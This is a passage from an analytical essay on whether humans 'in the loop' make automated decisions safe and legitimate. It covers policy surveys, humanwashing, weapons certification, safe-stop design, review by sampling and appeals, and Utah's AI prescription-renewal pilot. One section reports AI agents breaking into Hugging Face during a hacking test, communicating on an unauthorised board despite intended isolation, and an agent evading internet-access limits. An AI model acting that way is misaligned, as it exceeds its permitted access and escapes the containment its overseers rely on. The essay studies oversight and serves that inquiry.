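Appearances can still have value. American judges have to withdraw from a case even if they only appear biased, because the appearance could damage faith in the courts. But that rule requires the court to find another judge, while adding a powerless human would improve the court's appearance without requiring anything more of it. *Strange Loops* gives a better example, the delivery of bad news. When a hospital used a robot with a video screen to tell a patient that he was dying, his family was outraged, even though a real doctor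 was speaking on the screen. Many people think that someone should be in the room for such news, even if that person had no part in the diagnosis. Nobody has to pretend that the person did, so the example is a poor argument for deception.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green examined whether official promises of human oversight match what people can do. He surveyed 41 documents from around the world, including 23 laws or bills, and sorted them by the role they assign to the human.

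Twenty of the rules restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green points out that many of the most controversial systems already have a human who makes the final decision, so these rules don't affect them. Where the rules do apply, an agency may be able to avoid them by having someone approve the results.

Fourteen documents reassure the public that a judge or social worker can always override the software. Green replies that people often override it badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number in jail. They were also often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score. Other people override the software too rarely. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually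 were.

The other seven documents require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green thinks that the power to disagree often makes decisions worse, that explanations can make people trust wrong answers, and that nobody knows how to stop people from giving too much weight to whatever the software emphasizes.

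Green concludes that people can't reliably do what these policies require. But staff at the child maltreatment hotline caught many of the software's errors, as he acknowledges, and people who are better than a machine at a task often improve its results. His survey is strongest as a criticism of legislators who assume, without checking, that oversight works.

Green also concludes that these policies legitimize bad systems. When critics object that software is inaccurate or biased, an agency can answer that a human makes the final decision and buy the software anyway. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise, but described it as only a "second opinion" when people worried about its limits. The agency could take credit for the software's strengths and point to its staff when anyone mentioned the weaknesses.

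The Wisconsin Supreme Court ended up in a similar position when it ruled on Eric Loomis's sentence. It praised risk scores for helping judges make better decisions, but upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this, because scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and courts have no reason to use scores that may never do so.

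In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because facial recognition had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Suppose that officers reviewed 100 of its matches and rejected 80 of the 96 wrong ones. That would greatly improve the results, but 16 innocent people would still be under suspicion. If the city bought the system only because officers would check it, those 16 are worse off because of the promise of review. Evidence that a reviewer catches errors therefore can't fully answer Green's objection, because a reviewer can improve a system and also be the reason that people tolerate one they should have rejected.

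In the experiments on hybrid courts, even a perfunctory reviewer made an algorithm seem fair, which supports one step in this argument. The experiments don't show that officials buy worse systems as a result, a claim for which Green relies mainly on examples. He proposes making agencies justify an algorithm publicly before they use it.

### Humanwashing

Companies sometimes exaggerate how little their products harm the environment, which critics call greenwashing. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that companies and commentators use "human in the loop" in a similar way, to make a decision system look safe without disclosing its weaknesses. The comparison fits because someone refused a loan can't see whether an employee read the application, just as someone buying a shirt can't see the factory.

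Wilson and colleagues also object to the word "loop". In early work on remotely controlled machines, it described a circuit in which sensors sent information to a controller and the controller sent instructions back to the machine. A human could be part of that circuit, but a loan decision has no such circuit. People also talk of keeping a colleague "in the loop", which means only keeping them informed. A company that wants to suggest control can conveniently use the phrase because it can mean either controlling something or hearing about it.

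They propose that readers who see the phrase ask whether the human is helping to train the system or is involved in actual decisions. If it's the latter, they propose asking what difference the human is supposed to make and whether there is any evidence that they make it. If the human has no evident effect, the claim is probably humanwashing.

This test is useful for safety claims. A company that advertises a safeguard should be able to show that it works, though missing evidence doesn't prove that a reviewer is useless, because many organizations have never checked. The test is less suitable when the human is there for another reason. A senior official who signs every deportation order and can be questioned about it in court might not change a single result. The government would then be misleading people if it said that she prevents errors, but it could truthfully say that she answers for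 the orders, as long as she has the knowledge and power to do so.

Wilson and colleagues want researchers to observe what the people described as "in the loop" do at work, including how often they override the software. Their paper makes an argument but does not estimate how common humanwashing is.

### The case for a reassuring human

The best argument for keeping a human for the sake of trust is that a life-saving system can't save people who refuse to use it. Suppose a health service invites 100,000 people to a cancer screening. Software alone would prevent 5 deaths for every 1,000 people screened. Having a doctor review the results would lower that to 4.5, because the doctor sometimes dismisses a correct warning. Suppose also that, as in the experiment with the students, 26% of people come when the software works alone and 40% when a doctor is involved.

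The software alone would screen 26,000 people and prevent 130 deaths. With the doctor, the service would screen 40,000 and prevent 180. The doctor's review makes each screening slightly less effective but prevents 50 more deaths because more people attend. At these attendance rates, the service should keep the doctor unless review reduces the benefit below 3.25 deaths prevented per 1,000 people screened.

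In this example, trust matters because it affects outcomes. The doctor passes the equal-performance test in one sense, since there would be a reason to keep them even if the software read every scan perfectly. But that reason would last only as long as attendance depended on having a doctor. *Strange Loops* similarly allows that a human face can ease the transition to automation but need not be permanent.

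The argument requires good evidence that the system saves lives, because a reassuring doctor would bring patients to the clinic just as quickly if the software were useless. The argument is also strongest when the people who need reassurance are the ones at risk, as patients are. A token operator might reassure voters about an autonomous weapon, but the people it could wrongly kill live elsewhere and don't benefit from the voters' confidence. Similarly, a token judge might reassure the public about a sentencing algorithm, but its mistakes harm the defendant.

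It also requires honesty about what the human does. "A doctor reviews every result" would be true even if the doctor spent five seconds on each scan, but it would mislead most patients. The health service could instead say that software reads the scans, that a doctor looks at each result for about 20 seconds and changes roughly 1 in 300, and that trials have found the software at least as accurate without the doctor. A patient who still prefers to have a doctor involved would then be making an informed choice.

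An official might object that such honesty would destroy the trust the doctor was hired to create. In the experiments on hybrid courts, participants accepted a judge's review even when they were told it was brief, which is some reason for optimism. But people may react differently when they learn that the review does no good. If attendance collapsed after the health service published its figures, that would suggest patients had come because they believed the doctor was protecting them from errors. The service could then try to make that belief true by giving the doctor more time and only the cases where a second look helps. It could also give the doctor a different job, such as explaining results and answering questions, and tell patients that this is the doctor's role.

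## Human authority over rules, testing and deployment instead of each decision

If a health service sends its doctor only the results where a second look helps, software decides the rest alone. But people still choose which results the doctor sees, test the software, and can switch it off. If human decisions like these could provide the safety and moral authority that people expect from a human in the loop, nobody would have to approve every case.

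Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a developer studies results across many patients and retrains or redesigns the system. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. For instance, an officer who has read patients' reports might order a hospital to retrain its model. Gaube and colleagues think effective oversight often needs all three layers, so they don't propose replacing real-time oversight with the two slower ones.

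AI agents, which are programs that work through a task in many steps by themselves, sometimes produce far too much for anyone to review in real time. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. A person who spent 30 seconds on each item would need about 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour days, to review them all.

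OpenAI then used its authority over the whole system. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause, according to the Press Trust of India. People can pause training without reading 70,000 messages, but OpenAI's first pause came only after the break-in.

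### Certification of weapons before use

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, wants people to exercise most of their authority over weapons before launch. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she calls this "meaningful human certification" and divides it into two layers. In the first, a senior official certifies that a target is legitimate and states under what conditions. In the second, the weapon's makers and the armed forces that buy it must prove, through rigorous testing, that it identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances.

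Her evidence comes from two engagements, neither of which involved an autonomous weapon. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on an American radar plane had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the controller on the same plane who was talking to the F-15 pilots didn't know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

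In the other engagement, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a GPS-guided bomb flew to the coordinates the CIA had supplied, about 500 yards from the intended target, and killed three Chinese journalists.

Cummings distinguishes the two cases by their uncertainty. The fighter pilots met moving aircraft they hadn't expected and had little time to identify them. The embassy was a fixed building, and planners usually have days or weeks to study such a target. She thinks the most meaningful control over an attack on a fixed target comes when an official approves it. The pilot who later drops the bomb is busy flying, watching for missiles and coping with stress, so a cruise missile can often do the job better.

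Cummings would keep people in charge of identifying moving or unexpected targets until machines improve. When she wrote, software that recognized a school bus on the road could fail to recognize one lying on its side, as a bus might be on a battlefield. Computer vision has improved since then. She thinks armies would be obliged to use a weapon that proved better than people at this task.

The Black Hawk case shows that a decision made by trained people can still end in disaster. It doesn't show that a certified weapon would have done better, because only someone on the radar plane knew the crucial fact, and that person might not have passed it to a weapon either. The Belgrade bombing is a difficult case for Cummings's proposal because approving the target was the step that went wrong. She accepts this but argues that the line of accountability was clear. The CIA did dismiss one officer and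 reprimand several others in 2000. Discipline is often lighter when blame is spread among a pilot, a controller and a machine.

The strike on the school in Minab is another example of this weakness. Cummings's best example of a weapon that meets her standard is the Tomahawk, which can hit a fixed, well-mapped target from over 1,000 miles away. Tomahawks hit the school, and nothing in the public record suggests that they missed their assigned target. A weapon can pass every test and still kill children because an official certified the wrong building, or because the building changed after it was certified. A target's certification should probably expire, so that someone has to look at a recent image before an attack.

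Certifying the weapon itself is also difficult. Cummings admits that engineers can't yet predict when a vision system will misidentify something, and a test can only include conditions that somebody thought of. She would also end American weapon makers' legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents. That would give them a reason to test more carefully, and it would make it easier to trace an accident to people who understood the weapon and knew they might have to answer for it.

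Certification mainly addresses the safety claim. A commander who chooses a doctrine for Aegis similarly sets rules in advance, and can answer for that choice. But a certificate, however good the tests behind it, would not address the objection that it is disrespectful to kill a person without considering him.

### Written justification and public review

Cummings would approve a weapon once tests show that it outperforms people. Green would let the public reject a government algorithm even if tests showed the same. He concludes that people can't reliably oversee algorithms case by case, so he proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify a system in writing and get public approval before using it.

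The written report begins with whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban police facial recognition because he thinks greater accuracy or better review wouldn't fix what is wrong with it. For other uses, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If an algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests and the decision follows fixed rules, it can decide mostly by itself, and too much human involvement might worsen the results. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, Green would leave the decision to people unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

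An agency that wants people and software to work together must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing it first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the software. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring the staff, for example to see whether they override the software more often for people of one race than another. None of the policies he surveyed required such a test before deployment.

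The agency then publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must describe the proposed uses and effects, and the city council discusses them at a public meeting and can reject the proposal. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests adapting the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains how it took them into account.

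Giving a council the power to reject a system protects the right to decide better than adding a powerless reviewer does. The council then shares responsibility if the system is used. Green also wants to stop leaders from unfairly blaming staff. Leaders who adopt an algorithm without evidence that staff can oversee it shouldn't be able to punish staff when that oversight fails.

But a majority can approve a system whose mistakes harm other people. Residents who never expect to claim benefits might vote for software that saves money by refusing more claims. Public review needs some protection for the people whose cases the system will decide, such as legal limits that a vote can't remove.

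Green also places almost all the burden of proof on the algorithm. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 8% of 10,000 claims a year, and software would wrongly refuse 4%. If the report and the vote take two years, the delay causes 800 extra wrongful refusals. The delay may be justified to keep out bad systems, but an agency should also have to publish the error rate of its existing staff, so that voters can compare it with the software's.

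### Stopping safely when nobody can respond

When a system goes wrong within seconds, a public vote can't help, and often an overseer can't either. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the engineer John McDermid argues that people who may have to override a machine also need some knowledge from another source. A judge who reads a machine's recommended sentence can consult earlier cases, but someone who sees only the machine's account may just click "OK".

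McDermid thinks that if people can't intervene effectively, they must exercise control by deciding whether to let the system operate at all. Before they let it operate, they need good evidence that it can make itself safe. The simplest way to make it do so is an automated off switch. Stock exchanges, for example, use computers that suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a range people chose in advance, so nobody has to react in time.

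A car that develops a fault on a motorway has to keep driving until it reaches what engineers call a minimum risk state, such as standing at the side of the road. This might take tens of seconds, while a ship might need several days to reach port, or might stay where it is and wait for rescue. McDermid considers control during this period the hardest kind to assure, because the system has to keep working safely despite the fault that is forcing it to stop.

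A rule that tells a driverless car to pull over after a collision is usually safer than one that leaves it blocking traffic, but it can do harm when the car should stay still. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise told regulators that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

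Some systems have no safe state. A warship that switches off its missile defences during an attack may sink. A drone that loses contact could fly home or crash in an empty field, but its army would have to abandon the attack and might lose the drone.

In a benefits office, the definition of a safe stop depends on who or what it should protect. If software finds conflicting information about a claimant, it could freeze the payments, which protects the budget, or continue them until an official investigates, which protects someone who may have no other income. Engineers can build either version, but choosing between them is a moral and political decision, which officials can make openly before the system handles any claims.

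### Sampling and appeals

Suppose the office's software decides 10,000 claims and, like DocBot at its best, gets 1% wrong. Like the doctor who reviewed DocBot, the office's reviewer corrects 60% of errors and overturns 5% of correct decisions. As before, there are 100 errors without review and 535 if the reviewer checks every claim.

The office could instead have the reviewer check a random 5% of the claims. About 5 of those 500 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 3 of them but wrongly changes about 25 correct decisions, which leaves about 122 errors in total. Or the office could have the reviewer check only appeals. If 300 people appeal, including 70 of the 100 whose claims the software got wrong, the reviewer corrects 42 errors and makes about 12 new ones, which leaves about 70.

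| Arrangement | Cases a person sees | Errors left | What it gives those affected | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 100 | A quick decision | Nobody to ask, and faults can go unnoticed |
| Full review | 10,000 | 535 | A person looks at every case | The reviewer adds far more errors than they remove |
| Random 5% | 500 | About 122 | Some protection against widespread faults | No person looks at the other 9,500 cases |
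| Appeals | 300 | About 70 | A hearing for anyone who asks | Comes after the decision and misses people who don't appeal |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. Appeals work best here because 23% of the appealed decisions are wrong, compared with 1% of those in the random sample. If fewer than 24 of the 300 appeals had been justified, reviewing them would have increased the number of errors.

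Random checks look like a bad way to correct individual decisions, but they are more useful for finding faults in the software. In a normal sample of 500, this reviewer would object to about 28 decisions. If a fault raised the software's error rate to 10%, they would object to about 53, and the office would have a good reason to investigate. If the error rate only doubled to 2%, they would object to about 31, which could easily be chance. A more careful second check of the disputed decisions would help separate real errors from false alarms, so the office could correct the confirmed errors while spoiling fewer good decisions.

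A sample may miss faults that affect few people. If a fault affects 10 people, a 5% sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of them. An office that knows which cases mistakes harm most should therefore check more of those cases and fewer of the others.

Appeals have different gaps. Of the 100 people the software wronged, 30 never appeal, perhaps because they are ill, can't read the letter or don't realize the decision was wrong. Another 28 appeal and lose. People who can afford advice are likely to do better at both stages, which was Huq's worry about review on request. People also rarely appeal against a mistake in their favour, so a court that relied on appeals from defendants would not hear about people its software had wrongly released.

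Timing matters even more, because protection against irreversible harm has to come before a decision takes effect. An office can repay a claimant with interest, but it can't undo an eviction. Someone killed by a mistaken strike can't appeal, and their family can only ask for an explanation, compensation or punishment.

### Utah's plan to withdraw doctors in stages

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot is meant to move from human review of every request to review of a sample. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

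A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. The software can recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of doctor review for AI prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor. These options work better than an ordinary appeal because people can use them before the patient takes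 the medicine.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and objected that nobody had consulted the board beforehand (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). State officials refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). They added that Doctronic had to demonstrate safety before each new phase and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. This is a good defence of the first phase, but the board was also worried about what would happen once doctors stopped reviewing every renewal.

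TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports five months of results. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, who considered the software too cautious in 31% of them. At these rates, the software would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and doctors would want more information, such as a blood test, before renewing about 65 of them. If the rates stayed the same in the third phase, doctors would see only about 3 to 6 of those 65, and only after the software had issued the prescriptions.

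Wanting more information doesn't mean that a renewal would have hurt the patient. After about three months, the state office reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported as a minor-to-moderate risk at most.

However, agreement is a weak measure of safety. The doctors judged the renewals from information that the software had gathered, so they often lacked the independent knowledge that McDermid recommends. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, both the software and the doctor might miss it. Agreement would also rise if doctors got used to approving renewals. The draft safety plan lists agreement as a measure but doesn't say how high it must be to begin the next phase. The state could learn more by planting some unsafe renewals and by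 checking a sample of renewals against patients' full medical records.

The first phase is also small. Even if none of the 250 patients suffered serious harm, the state could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1 in 83. Reviewing another 1,000 patients and again finding no serious harm would lower that limit to about 1 in 417, which is still high for a service that might one day handle millions of refills.

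Utah has also exercised authority through rules that protect every patient. The list of about 190 drugs excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. It also proposed that the software ask about signs of bleeding before renewing certain blood thinners, and send the case to a doctor if the patient reports any. A rule like this doesn't depend on a doctor noticing the problem.

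The memorandum also cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed drugs is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year, which is a good reason not to treat refusal as the safe choice. But people stop taking medicine for many reasons besides the trouble of getting a refill, so the pilot could prevent only some of these deaths. The office acknowledged on its status page that it didn't yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

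The planned withdrawal of doctors had not begun by October, when Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every recommended renewal. The pilot therefore shows how a government can plan to withdraw human review, but not yet whether withdrawing it is safe.

Utah is nevertheless extending the approach. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots, for physical therapy, refills and acne treatment, which also begin with review by licensed professionals. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, two doctors will review every acne prescription at first, and the company must report adverse events within 24 hours. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports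 that the state has also announced a network of outside evaluators. Outside evaluation should make the evidence more trustworthy, because a company that pays for reviews would save money by finding them unnecessary.

### When nobody decides the particular case

When people control only the rules, testing and deployment, they may all avoid making the decision that matters to the person affected. Suppose a woman dies in the third phase after a renewal that no doctor checked. The legislators voted for a programme of experiments, the officials approved a list of drugs, the engineers tested the system's average performance and the doctors reviewed a sample of renewals. All of them could truthfully say that they never decided whether this woman should get this drug. With a human in the loop, at least one person would have signed off on her renewal.

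Utah's documents show how easily this could happen. Under the draft agreement, Doctronic is fully responsible for running the system, and the state does not endorse it. But according to the memorandum, Doctronic stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the damages limit for renewals in the pilot. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar cited by TechTarget, still found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She also warned that companies can change a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny, which would leave officials responsible for software they never examined.

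A human in the loop can avoid making the decision too, by approving whatever appears on the screen. People who make rules don't have to be anonymous. For each system, a government could name one official who must publish how many errors they expect, can stop the system and must meet people it has seriously harmed. An official who approves a system that makes 10,000 decisions with a 1% error rate would then know that they were accepting about 100 mistakes, and that they might soon have to meet some of the people harmed.

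The patient's family would then have someone who could explain why the state allowed renewals without a doctor's review, and whom they could fairly blame if the evidence had been poor. But no one would have considered her case before she received the drug. Most people renewing a blood-pressure tablet probably wouldn't mind, but a defendant facing ten years in prison might mind a great deal, because the official who approved the sentencing software doesn't know about their case and so can't show them mercy.
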